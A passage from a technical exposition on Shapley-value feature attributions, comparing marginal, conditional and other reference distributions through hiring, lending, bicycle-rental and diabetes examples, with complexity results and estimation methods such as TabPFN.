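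Cifuentes and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this difficulty in general unless P = NP. They show that, for decision trees, deciding whether any distribution in the region brings an attribution up to a given threshold is NP-complete. The problem is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, because a proposed corner can be checked by computing the attribution once, which is fast for a tree with independent features. It is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

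Cifuentes and colleagues show this by encoding vertex cover, a well-known hard problem, as a question about attributions. The problem is to decide whether some set of at most k points in a network includes at least one end of every link. They build a decision tree with a feature for each point, and let each feature's probability range from 0 to 1. At a corner of this region, every probability is either 0 or 1, and the points with probability 0 are the selected ones. In their tree, each link without a selected end lowers the attribution a lot, and each selected point lowers it a little. The attribution reaches the threshold only if the selection covers every link with at most k points. A fast way to find the highest attribution would therefore also be a fast way to solve vertex cover.

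Other questions are just as hard. Deciding whether a feature's attribution can be positive under one distribution in the region and negative under another is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether it can be zero. Deciding whether one feature ranks at least as high as another under every distribution is complete for coNP, the class in which a "no" answer is quick to check. These are worst-case results for large numbers of features. With eight features, the region has only 256 corners, and a computer can check them all.

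### House prices in California

Cifuentes and colleagues used the California Housing dataset, which has 20,640 rows and eight features. They turned the seven numerical features into yes-or-no features by splitting each at its average, and split ocean proximity into inland and everything else. A decision tree trained on 70% of the data predicted whether the median house value was above average with 80% accuracy.

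To simulate uncertainty about the population, they drew five samples of a given size and computed each feature's frequency in each sample. Each feature's range was the median of its five frequencies, plus or minus their standard deviation. They then computed the attributions for 20 random rows at every corner of the region, and repeated this with sample sizes from 0.1% to 50% of the data.

For one of these rows, median income and ocean proximity were always the top two features. With samples of 0.4%, or about 80 rows each, ocean proximity ranked first at all but 4 of the 256 corners, where median income ranked first. With samples of 6.4%, the order of these two was the same at every corner, but the order of latitude and longitude still varied, with latitude below longitude at 179 corners.

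Two attributions can have overlapping intervals and still keep their order if they rise and fall together. With the smallest of these samples, the interval for housing age overlapped with those for longitude, latitude and population, but housing age ranked above all three at every corner. The reliable way to check the order of two attributions is to compute the difference between them at each corner.

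When each sample held 6.4% of the data, the order of the top three features still depended on the distribution for four of the 20 rows. With samples of 12.8%, the full ranking depended on it for ten rows, even though five samples of that size can cover more than half of the dataset. Much of this may be reshuffling among features with small attributions, but many readers of an explanation would get a list of the top three reasons.

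The experiment probably understates the uncertainty because it varies the frequencies but keeps the features independent. Cifuentes and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reason to expect independence in this dataset, and latitude and longitude are clearly related in a state that runs diagonally along a coast. A range of one standard deviation from five samples is also not guaranteed to contain the true frequency.

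### Uncertainty inside the trees

Attribution intervals can also describe uncertainty about the model. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reference distribution fixed and varies the outputs of a decision tree's leaves, the end points that hold its predictions. If 20 of the 60 training rows in a leaf belong to the class of interest, the leaf's output is 1/3. One extra row with an unknown label could change this to anything from 20/61 to 21/61. The user chooses how many such imaginary rows to add in total, and the method finds the lowest and highest attributions these rows could produce.

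This problem has a fast exact solution for a single tree. An attribution is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs, and the outputs are never multiplied together as the probabilities were in the formula for the lender, so each leaf can be pushed up or down according to the sign of its weight alone. The imaginary rows must then be distributed among the leaves. Each further row in a leaf has a smaller effect than the one before, so the best method is to place the rows one at a time, always where the next has the largest effect. For a forest, Zhu and colleagues use an approximation that may make the intervals too wide but never too narrow.

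The method was tested on a tree that predicts diabetes, with two imaginary rows. For a patient whom the tree classed as not diabetic, blood glucose had an attribution of −0.137, whose size could range from 0.133 to 0.141. Body mass index had an attribution of −0.130, whose size could range from 0.122 to 0.135. These ranges overlap, so it is unclear which feature matters more, but both are well above age, whose attribution was at most 0.073 in size.

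Zhu and colleagues also compared their interval widths with how much the attributions varied when they retrained the model on 100 resamples of the training data. Across four datasets, the rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.92 for forests but only between 0.36 and 0.57 for single trees. Retraining a single tree can change which features it splits on and where. The intervals leave out this variation because they hold the tree's structure fixed.

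## The marginal data distribution

The marginal data distribution takes its references from real rows of data. For each composite input, all the absent features take their values from the same row, whether or not that row resembles the explained input on the features that are present. With a background dataset of n rows, r₁ to rₙ, the value function is the model's average output on n composite inputs:

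$$v(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n} f(z(x,r_b,S)).$$

The resulting attributions are marginal Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi call them Random Baseline Shapley, and much of the software uses the term "interventional", after a causal argument for using them. According to Chen and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee first defined SHAP with the conditional distribution and suggested the marginal one because conditional averages are hard to compute. Many people now get marginal values without choosing them. For example, the SHAP package's explainer for tree models computes them by default whenever the user supplies a background dataset.

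The product of marginals also draws values from the data, but it can combine values from different rows. Suppose a lender's model uses age and years of work experience. When both are absent, the product of marginals can produce a 22-year-old with 30 years of experience, while the marginal distribution takes both values from the same person and so produces that combination only if the data contain it. When only experience is absent, the two methods do the same thing, and either can give a 22-year-old applicant 30 years of experience. The marginal distribution therefore keeps the relationships among absent features, as *QuadraSHAP* (2026) notes, but breaks those between absent and present ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that people use the marginal distribution more often because it assumes less independence than the product of marginals.

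The marginal distribution and the product of marginals can give different value functions only for coalitions that leave out at least two features, which in the hiring example means only the empty coalition. For the model that hires men who lift well, v(∅) is 0.5 under the marginal distribution, which is the share of applicants the company actually hires, and 0.45 under the product of marginals. Using the marginal distribution therefore reduces the total to divide by 0.05 and lowers each feature's value by half that amount. "Male" falls from 0.075 to 0.05 and "good lifter" from 0.475 to 0.45.

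The differences are often small on real data too. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that the marginal distribution and the product of marginals ranked features similarly across their datasets. Participants' odds of rating an explanation as clear were 1.52 times the average with the product of marginals and 1.18 times with the marginal distribution, but this difference may be due to chance. Neither method reliably made participants' decisions more accurate.

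### An average of single-reference attributions

The averaging theorem used for the uniform distribution and the product of marginals also applies here, because each reference has the same weight for every coalition. By linearity, each marginal Shapley value is the average of the single-reference attributions over the rows of the background dataset. The theorem doesn't cover the conditional definition, whose weights depend on the coalition.

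In the hiring example, 10% of applicants are women who lift poorly, 40% are men who lift poorly and 50% are men who lift well. Weighting the single-reference attributions for "male" and "good lifter" by these shares gives

$$0.1\,(0.5,\,0.5) + 0.4\,(0,\,1) + 0.5\,(0,\,0) = (0.05,\,0.45),$$

the same figures as before. Some software computes marginal Shapley values in this way, one background row at a time.

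Averaging the attributions over many references can give a different result from computing them once against the average reference. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) correct an earlier version of their method, DeepSHAP. The earlier version compared the explained input with the mean input, which gives marginal Shapley values for linear models but not in general. In the hiring example, using the mean applicant as the reference gave attributions of 0.075 and 0.475 with one program and 0.5 each with another, and neither pair matches the averaged attributions of 0.05 and 0.45.

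Chen, Lundberg and Lee also compared a single reference with many on a neural network that classifies small photographs. Dark pixels got very little attribution when the reference was an all-black image, even where they looked important and made up much of the picture. They got a large share when the attributions were averaged over 1,000 random training images used as references. A dark pixel rarely matches the same pixel in all of those images, so averaging can give it some attribution.

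The theorem also limits how much the choice of references can change an attribution. The uniform distribution, the product of marginals and the marginal distribution all average the same single-reference attributions, but with different weights. A weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest values, so a feature's attribution stays within the range of its single-reference attributions under any weighting. The width of that range is the most that changing the weights can alter the attribution, and it can be computed before choosing them.

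For the model that hires men who lift well, the range for both features is 0 to 1, so no reference distribution can make either attribution negative. The limits are tighter if all the references are real applicants. No women in this population lift well, so the attributions become

$$\phi_{\text{male}} = \tfrac{1}{2}P(0,0), \qquad \phi_{\text{lifter}} = \tfrac{1}{2}P(0,0) + P(1,0).$$

Whichever applicants the company picks for comparison, the Shapley value of "male" can't be higher than 0.5 or higher than that of "good lifter". It can be zero, though, if the company compares the man only with other men.

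### Ignored features and rare values

Marginal Shapley values are zero for any feature the model ignores. Adding such a feature to a coalition changes the composite input but not the output, so its attribution is zero against every reference and therefore on average. Merrick and Taly prove this for every reference distribution that uses the same weights for all coalitions. For the model that hires all men, "male" gets 0.1 and "good lifter" gets 0, although the two are related in the data.

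A nonzero attribution, if computed exactly, therefore proves that the model uses the feature. Chen and colleagues consider this useful for debugging. For example, weight and body mass index are closely related, and marginal Shapley values can help a developer find out which of them a model relies on. As with a single reference, a zero attribution doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature.

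Sundararajan and Najmi show that linearity and demand monotonicity also hold after averaging over references. Symmetry often fails, as it does for the model that hires men who lift well. The attributions of its two features differ by 0.4, the same as under the product of marginals, because the difference depends only on how common each feature value is.

Attributions can therefore change when the applicants change and the model doesn't. Suppose that next year half of the applicants are men who lift well and half are women who lift poorly. The same man would then get 0.25 for each feature. An auditor who tracked the attribution for "male" would see it rise from 0.05 to 0.25 and might conclude that the company had started to put more weight on sex. The auditor can check whether the model itself has changed by keeping the background dataset fixed.

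### When positive and negative values cancel

An average can also hide an important feature. Merrick and Taly trained a model on 2011 data to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the hour, temperature, humidity, season and whether it was a working day. They explained its prediction of 210 rentals for 9 pm on 8 May 2012. The average prediction was 151. The marginal Shapley values were 47 for temperature, 7 for humidity, 3 for the hour, 2 for the season and 1 for working day.

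Merrick and Taly found that the hour had the largest attribution, ignoring signs, in over 60% of the single-reference comparisons. These attributions were widely spread on both sides of zero, so they nearly cancelled when averaged, and a reader who saw only the average would conclude that the hour hardly matters. More background rows would not fix this, because the true average is close to zero.

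The figure of 3 is correct as a comparison with the average over all the references. It suggests that 9 pm is neither especially busy nor especially quiet. But it misleads a reader who wants to know whether the model relies on the hour. Merrick and Taly recommend plotting the single-reference attributions, or at least checking their variance and interquartile range, before relying on the mean.

They also suggest clustering the references. Each reference gives a list of five attributions, one per feature. Merrick and Taly grouped these lists with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into k groups so that each point is close to the mean of its group. They then reported the mean attributions for each group:

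| Share of references | Average prediction | Hour | Temperature | Working day | Humidity | Season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | 14 | −28 | 3 | −1 |
| 27.6% | 28 | 140 | 32 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | 58 | 16 | 9 | −1 |
| 32.5% | 131 | 31 | 38 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | 107 | 13 | 9 | 9 |

The second group has an average prediction of 28 rentals and probably consists mostly of late-night hours. Compared with this group, 9 pm adds 140 rentals. The third group has an average of 375 and probably consists mostly of rush hours. Compared with this group, 9 pm subtracts 247. Multiplying the hour's contribution relative to each group by that group's share gives about −11, 39, −26, 10 and −9, which add up to 3. Their absolute values add up to 95, compared with 47 for temperature.

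By the averaging theorem, each row of the table is a set of marginal Shapley values computed with that group as the background dataset. Clustering therefore splits the overall explanation into several narrower ones without changing what the numbers mean.

Merrick and Taly found similar cancellation in their income model. For the highly educated person with a low predicted chance of earning more than $50,000, education had a marginal Shapley value of −0.01. Education raised the prediction by 0.08 relative to a group containing 28% of the references, but lowered it by 0.47 relative to another containing 2.1%. More than half of the references fell into a group with an average prediction of 0.04 and almost no attribution for any feature. These people resembled the person being explained, so including them pulled each feature's average attribution towards zero.

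Clustering has drawbacks. The bicycle explanation grows from five attributions to 25, and readers still need to know what kinds of hours each group contains. Merrick and Taly chose the number of groups, five, arbitrarily. With one group the method returns the ordinary mean, and with as many groups as references it lists every comparison separately. The groups also depend on the explained input, so the method may group references differently for two applicants.

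People also use k-means on the background data itself. Chen, Lundberg and Lee cluster people by features such as age and sex to select a comparison group. Others use clustering to replace a large background dataset with a few representative rows. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that changing the background dataset changes the distribution that the method approximates. The result is a single average for a different target quantity, in which positive and negative values can still cancel.

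### Inputs that cannot occur

Although every reference is a real row, the composite inputs may be impossible. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of a loan model whose inputs include both age and life stage. Age determines life stage, so a 35-year-old is always "middle". To explain why the model rejected a 35-year-old, the usual method combines the applicant's age with the life stage of, say, a 63-year-old, and so evaluates the model on a 35-year-old who is "older".

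Life stage was the most important feature, with an attribution of +0.2299. Lee and colleagues then changed the value function so that life stage always matched age when age was present. The attribution for life stage fell to zero, and age became the most important feature. They computed both sets of attributions exactly, using every coalition and every background row, so the difference isn't sampling error.

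Lee and colleagues call the original attribution an artifact of impossible inputs. That is true of its size, but a nonzero marginal Shapley value also shows that the model uses life stage. Their corrected explanation gives life stage a value of zero because it adds nothing once age is known. The original attribution would be more useful to a developer who wanted to remove life stage from the model.

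More generally, nobody has checked how the model behaves on such inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) points out that a model can match the truth perfectly on all realistic inputs and still give arbitrary outputs elsewhere. Its test error would be zero, but its marginal Shapley values could be far from those of the true relationship. The paper also describes an attack that exploits this, in which researchers took models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature such as race and altered their outputs only on unrealistic inputs. The models still discriminated against real people, but the attribution for race disappeared.

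The hiring example shows the same dependence on a smaller scale. A third model hires all good lifters. Every good lifter in the population is a man, so this model makes the same decisions about real applicants as the one that hires men who lift well. The two would disagree only about women who lift well. Yet the marginal Shapley values for "male" and "good lifter" are 0 and 0.5 for the new model, compared with 0.05 and 0.45 for the other.

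Whether this is a fault depends on what the reader wants to know. The attributions correctly show that one model uses sex and the other doesn't, and the difference would matter to a woman who applied and could lift well. But if the models had been trained on this population, their training data would have included no such woman, and their outputs for her would be extrapolations.

Taufiq and colleagues propose to leave out unrealistic composite inputs. They train a classifier to recognise a set Z of realistic inputs and average the model's output over the composite inputs in Z only. Writing z for z(x, r, S), the value function becomes

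$$v(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_r\big[f(z)\,\mathbf{1}(z \in Z)\big]}{P(z \in Z)},$$

where **1**(z ∈ Z) is 1 if the composite input is realistic and 0 if it isn't. In the hiring example, Z contains every combination except a woman who lifts well. Applying the formula to the three models gives these attributions:

| Model | Marginal: male | Marginal: good lifter | Realistic inputs only: male | Realistic inputs only: good lifter |
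|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires men who lift well | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hires all good lifters | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hires all men | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first two models now get the same explanation because outputs for people who don't exist no longer affect the result. If the classifier recognised these people as unrealistic, an attacker could not hide discrimination by altering the outputs for them.

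The last row shows a drawback: "good lifter" now gets as much attribution as "male", even though the model that hires all men does not use lifting ability. When only "good lifter" is present, the formula excludes the female references, because combining them with the applicant's lifting ability would produce a woman who lifts well. Only men remain, so the average output rises from 0.9 to 1. The weights of the references now depend on which features are present, so the averaging theorem no longer applies, and unused features are no longer guaranteed to get zero attribution.

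## The conditional distribution, and when the four definitions agree

The conditional distribution takes the values of absent features only from inputs that match the explained input on the present ones. If X is a random row of the data and x_S stands for the explained input's values on the features in S, the value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big],$$

the model's average output over all inputs that share those values. The resulting attributions are conditional Shapley values.

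Sundararajan and Najmi describe the calculation on a dataset as successive deletion of rows. For each ordering of the features, the calculation starts with the model's average output over all rows. It then goes through the features in order, each time deleting the rows that differ from the explained input on that feature. The resulting change in the average is the feature's marginal contribution. The remaining rows already have the explained input's values for the present features, so every composite input is a real row and none is impossible.

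The hiring example needs only four averages for each model:

| Features present | Matching applicants | Average output: hires all men | Average output: hires men who lift well |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Male | Men | 1 | 0.556 |
| Good lifter | Good lifters, all of them men | 1 | 1 |
| Both | Men who lift well | 1 | 1 |

For the model that hires all men, each feature raises the average by 0.1 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so each is attributed 0.05. For the model that hires men who lift well, "male" gets half of 0.056, or 0.028, and "good lifter" gets the average of 0.5 and 0.444, or 0.472.

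The model that hires all good lifters, whatever their sex, also gets attributions of 0.028 and 0.472, because it makes the same decision as the other model for everyone in the data. Leaving out unrealistic composite inputs also gave the two models matching explanations, but with attributions of 0 and 0.5. That method still compared the applicant with women when "male" was present. The conditional distribution compares him only with men, who are a little more likely to lift well than applicants in general.

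### Credit for an ignored feature

The model that hires all men does not use lifting ability, yet "good lifter" gets half of the total. Suppose "good lifter" comes first in the ordering. No woman in this population lifts well, so deleting the poor lifters also deletes all the women. Only men remain, the model hires all of them, and the average rises from 0.9 to 1. Adding "male" next changes nothing. Under the marginal distribution, the female references would stay and the average would still be 0.9.

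How much credit an ignored feature receives depends on how closely it is related to the features the model uses. Take a model that outputs the first of two features. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is ρ, and the explained input is (1,1). Given only that the second feature is 1, the expected value of the first is ρ. The ignored feature therefore gets ρ/2 and the other gets 1 − ρ/2. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 0.4 and 0.6, and the split approaches one half each as the correlation approaches 1. In a real-data example from Chen and colleagues, a model predicted mortality without using body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index high importance, because it is correlated with influential features such as arm circumference and systolic blood pressure.

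Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of the dummy axiom, which they state in terms of the model. They worry that a large conditional attribution could lead an auditor to conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature, even if the developer has removed it completely. Merrick and Taly raise the opposite problem. A hiring model that decides on sex alone gets equal attributions for sex and lifting ability, which makes it look less biased than it is.

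The same attribution can also be read as a correct account of what can be inferred from each feature about the model's output. The conditional average is the guess at that output with the smallest mean squared error for someone who knows only the features in S. Anyone who learns that an applicant lifts well can be sure that the model will hire him, since he must be a man. On this reading no axiom fails, because "good lifter" changes v and so is not a dummy player. Chen and colleagues accept both kinds of explanation, and recommend marginal values for understanding a model's functional form and conditional values for understanding its informational dependencies.

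They suggest that conditional values can help detect a model that relies on a protected characteristic through related features. In the hiring example, suppose the company uses the model that hires all good lifters, and it rejects a woman who lifts poorly. Her marginal Shapley values are 0 for sex and −0.5 for lifting ability. Her conditional values are −0.25 each, because in this population her sex alone is enough to predict the rejection. The marginal value of 0 is the right answer if she wants to know whether the company's rule uses sex, but the conditional value of −0.25 is more informative if she wants to know whether women ever get hired. However, a nonzero conditional value doesn't prove that the model uses a feature, and treating it as proof will sometimes lead people to accuse a model wrongly.

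Relationships between features can also reverse the direction of an attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two yes-or-no features and the model 100x + y, where the inputs (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) are equally common. Raising y from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1, but the attribution of y falls from about 16.1 for the input (1,0) to about −7.9 for (1,1). This happens because y is 0 only when x is 1, so learning that y is 0 raises the expected output. The fall in attribution violates demand monotonicity, and a reader who compared the two explanations might think that raising y lowers the model's output.

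Their claim that conditional values also break linearity is less convincing. They explain the model x + y² at a rare input, (5,5), in data where nearly all inputs are (1,1) or (1,2), in equal numbers. When they explain y² and x separately, with only one feature in each game, y gets an attribution of 22.5 from y² and nothing from x. When they explain the sum, y gets 13.25. But under the conditional definition, a feature that the model ignores can still get credit, so both features have to be players in both games. Then y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to 13.25 as linearity requires. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) list linearity among the basic properties of the conditional definition in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*.

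### When no other row matches

The deletion procedure needs matching rows, and with continuous features there may be none. The loan applicant has a predicted default probability of 0.30, against an average of 0.14. If nobody else in the data has exactly the same income, credit score or number of new accounts, matching on whichever feature comes first deletes every other applicant. That feature gets the whole difference of 0.16, and the other two get nothing. Each feature comes first in a third of the orderings, so each gets about 0.053 on average.

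Sundararajan and Najmi point out that, for any model, if each value of the explained input is unique in the data, all features get equal attributions, including features that the model ignores. The explanation then contains no information beyond the prediction and the average prediction. It also depends on how precisely the data is recorded, because incomes rounded to the nearest thousand match more often than incomes recorded to the cent.

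They tested this on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features: age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood serum measurements. They used lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, to train a linear model that predicts how far the disease will progress in a year. The model kept only body mass index, blood pressure and the fifth serum measurement. Single-reference attributions for the seven unused features were zero, but the conditional ones were not. Across 20 patients, the conditional attributions for body mass index varied more than those for sex. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make each patient's ten conditional attributions identical.

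A common remedy is smoothing, which accepts rows that are close to the explained input instead of requiring an exact match. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting values as close if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, and the attributions changed with the setting. One example was the attribution to the second serum measurement, which many readers would expect to be zero because the model doesn't use that feature. They found no clear way to decide how much smoothing to do. A narrow window leaves few rows to average, while a wide one includes patients who are not much like the one being explained. Chen and colleagues add that smoothing doesn't fully solve the problem when there are many features, because few rows are close on all of them.

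### Estimating the conditional distribution

Most current methods therefore fit a statistical model, in one of two main ways. Monte Carlo methods estimate how the absent features are distributed given the present ones, draw values from that estimate, and average the outputs of the model being explained. Regression methods train a second model to predict that model's output from the present features alone. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) compared both on simulated and real data. Parametric methods, which assume a known family of distributions such as the normal, were generally the most accurate when the researcher could specify the distribution almost correctly. Regression methods were often slow to train but quick to produce explanations, and Monte Carlo methods were the other way round.

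The most accurate regression approach trains a separate model for every coalition, which takes a lot of computation. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) avoid this by using TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a new dataset as part of its input and makes predictions for it without further training. For each coalition, they give it the features in the coalition and the original model's outputs, and it estimates the expected output at the explained input.

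They first tested this on simulated data with eight normally distributed features, for which they could calculate the true attributions. TabPFN was the best of the regression methods, but parametric methods that assumed a normal or nearly normal distribution did better. The parametric methods were notably less accurate on data from a different family of distributions.

Nobody knows the true attributions for real data, so Olsen and Christensen measured the average squared gap between each v(S) and the model's actual prediction on five real datasets. The conditional average minimises this gap, so a lower score suggests a better estimate. On an abalone dataset with eight features, TabPFN scored 3.3% better than the previous best method and took about four minutes instead of nearly 12 hours, though the two ran on different hardware.

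Results were worse when the explained model had abrupt jumps, as models built from decision trees do. For a random forest that predicts wine quality, the best method scored 0.071. TabPFN, fitted separately for each coalition, scored between 0.129 and 0.145, and assuming that the features were independent scored 0.145. These figures, from Olsen and Christensen's own tests, don't support their description of TabPFN as only marginally worse than the best method in such cases. Olsen and Christensen recommend choosing a regression method that resembles the model being explained, which means the best estimator can change with the model even if the data stay the same.

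The method that assumes independence draws absent features without regard to the present ones, so it computes marginal values. On the abalone data, where the continuous features have an average correlation of 0.89, it scored 9.144, against 1.142 for the best version of TabPFN. That score is a serious error if the goal is to estimate conditional Shapley values, but it doesn't count against the method for someone who wants marginal ones.

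The choice of estimator can change the attributions even in the hiring example. Chen and colleagues describe path-dependent TreeSHAP, a fast method for tree models. When the tree splits on an absent feature, the method follows both branches and weights them by the share of the data that went each way. Suppose a tree for the rule "hire men who lift well" splits on sex first and then, for men, on lifting ability. With only "good lifter" present, the method gives the male branch a weight of 0.9 and returns 0.9, although the exact conditional average is 1. The attributions are 0.078 for "male" and 0.422 for "good lifter". If the tree splits on lifting ability first, they are 0 and 0.5. Both trees make the same decision about every applicant, but neither result equals the exact 0.028 and 0.472. For the model that hires all men, the method gives "good lifter" zero when the tree has a single split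 on sex, so it can remove the credit to ignored features that distinguishes the conditional definition.

### The hiring results side by side

The table lists the attributions under every reference so far for the man who lifts well. The second model's figures with the mean applicant as the reference are calculated for a program that multiplies the two features.

| Reference | Hires all men: male | Hires all men: good lifter | Hires men who lift well: male | Hires men who lift well: good lifter |
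|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who lifts poorly (0,0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Woman who lifts well (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Man who lifts poorly (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Man who lifts well (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean applicant (0.9, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Uniform distribution | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Product of marginals | 0.1 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Marginal distribution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
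| Conditional distribution | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |

The marginal and conditional rows have the same totals, 0.1 for one model and 0.5 for the other. Both start from the average prediction over the real data, because there is nothing to condition on when no features are present, and they differ only in how they divide the total among the features. Only the conditional row gives "good lifter" a nonzero attribution, 0.05, when the model hires all men. No weighted average of the four single-reference attributions for that feature could produce this value, because all four are zero.

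### When the definitions agree

If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional definitions give the same attributions for any model. Sundararajan and Najmi prove this by comparing the value functions. The marginal v(S) fixes the present features and averages over the absent ones. The conditional v(S) does the same but uses only the inputs that match the present features. Under independence, the absent features have the same distribution in those inputs as in all inputs, so the two averages are equal for every coalition. The product of marginals also gives the same attributions, because multiplying the frequencies of independent features gives back the original distribution. The uniform distribution does too if, in addition, every value of each feature is equally common.

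The marginal and conditional value functions agree for every model when the features are independent, but they can also agree for some models when the features are dependent. Suppose the inputs (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1) are equally common. The features are dependent, because one is always zero when the other isn't. But each feature averages zero whatever the other's value, and a linear model's average output depends only on those averages, so the two value functions agree for every linear model. Sarpong and Commey's statement that the functions agree only under independence, and that the Shapley values differ in all other cases, is therefore too strong.

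Independence has to hold in the distribution that the calculation uses. A sample of a few hundred rows will rarely show exact independence, even if the two features are independent in the population. If the values are continuous, matching rows in that sample still gives every feature an equal attribution, while the marginal values are approximately correct.

For a linear model, marginal Shapley values equal the single-reference attributions against the mean input, whether or not the features are independent, because averaging β_i(x_i − x′_i) over references replaces the reference value with its mean. The model that hires all men is linear, since its output is the value of "male", so the mean applicant and the marginal distribution both give 0.1 and 0 in the table. The conditional distribution gives 0.05 and 0.05 because the features are dependent. With a linear model and independent features,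 all three would agree.

Even when the definitions agree, the attributions can behave in ways people might not expect. In another example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the features x and y are independent, and x is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The explained input has x = 2. If the model is √x + y, x gets an attribution of about 0.032. If the model is x + y, a change in x has a larger effect everywhere in this range, but x gets exactly zero because 2 is the average value of x.

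Single-reference attributions are also a limiting case of conditional attributions, but only under an artificial distribution in which each feature independently takes its explained value with a small probability ε and its reference value otherwise. Once the present features are fixed at their explained values, the absent ones are almost certain to have their reference values, so v(S) is close to the model's output on the single composite input. For the model that hires men who lift well, with the reference (0,0), each feature gets (1 − ε²)/2. With ε = 0.01 that is 0.49995, and it approaches the single-reference value of 0.5 as ε shrinks. However, ε must stay above zero, because otherwise the explained values would never occur and could not be conditioned on. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that any difference between single-reference and conditional attributions can be explained by the choice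 of distribution. This is mathematically true, but the distribution used here only restates the reference point and doesn't describe any population.

### What can be computed efficiently

The definitions also differ in how long an exact calculation takes. Van den Broeck and colleagues studied the conditional definition with a very simple kind of dependence, in which one yes-or-no feature influences all the others and is the only link between them. Their model outputs the value of that one feature, as the model that hires all men does with "male". Even so, deciding whether an attribution exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases. The marginal Shapley values of the same model take one subtraction. For a man, "male" gets 1 minus the share of men, and every other feature gets zero.

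Exact conditional Shapley values are hard to compute even when the distribution is a finite dataset. Averaging the model's output over all the rows takes one pass through the data, but each of the 2^d coalitions can keep a different set of matching rows. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that the exact calculation is #P-hard, which puts it with the problems of counting solutions rather than finding one. So no fast algorithm can compute exact conditional values for decision trees in general, unless these hard problems also have fast solutions. An earlier paper on tree models had claimed to provide such an algorithm.

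*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares how hard single-reference, marginal and conditional values are to compute. For decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles that add up numerical outputs, single-reference and marginal values take polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This is true whether the background distribution is a dataset or a hidden Markov model, a broad family of distributions in which unobserved states link the features. Conditional values for the same models are NP-hard to compute on datasets and #P-hard for hidden Markov models. If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional values are equal, so this gap disappears.

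For other models, Shapley values are hard to compute under every definition, even with a single reference. Marzouk and colleagues show this for ensembles in which each tree votes yes or no and the majority wins. They start from the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies all m conditions in a logical formula. They build one tree per condition, which votes yes if the condition holds and an extra feature is switched on. They also add m − 1 trees that always vote no, so the ensemble outputs yes only if all m conditions hold. The explained input is all ones and the reference is all zeros, so the composite inputs cover every possible assignment. The extra feature gets a positive attribution exactly when one of these assignments satisfies the formula. Similar results hold for several kinds of neural network.

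The gap has since widened for marginal values. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) prove that, with enough processors working in parallel, the time needed to compute exact marginal values for trees, tree ensembles and linear models grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. They also show that for neural networks whose weights and signals are all +1 or −1, computing exact marginal values takes polynomial time if the network's width is limited, but remains hard if only its depth is limited.

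These are worst-case results, and with two features any of the definitions can be worked out by hand. But the number of coalitions becomes a burden even with fairly few features. Olsen and Christensen used only datasets small enough for them to go through every coalition. The largest dataset had 14 features, and so 16,384 coalitions. Estimating the conditional Shapley values for 162 people in that dataset, with a separate fit for each coalition, took from about 11 hours to three days, depending on the version of TabPFN and its settings.

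## How many background rows are used

Marginal Shapley values take less computation than conditional ones, but the computation still grows in proportion to the number of background rows, because the model runs once per row for every coalition. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 credit applicants against 100 rows. At that rate, 1,000 rows would take ten days. Most people therefore replace the full data with a much smaller background dataset.

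Using fewer background rows can change the attributions in two ways. If the rows are a random sample, the attributions still estimate the values that the full data would give, with random error that shrinks as the sample grows. If the rows are a condensed summary of the data, such as 100 typical applicants, they form a different reference distribution, so the attributions estimate a different quantity. Repeating the calculation with newly drawn rows reveals random error, but a summary can give nearly identical attributions every time and still be far from the full-data result.

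### The standard error

By the averaging theorem, N random rows give a sample mean of the single-reference attributions, with the usual standard error,

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the single-reference attributions. The sum of N independent draws has a variance of Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N, and the standard error is the square root of that. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rows.

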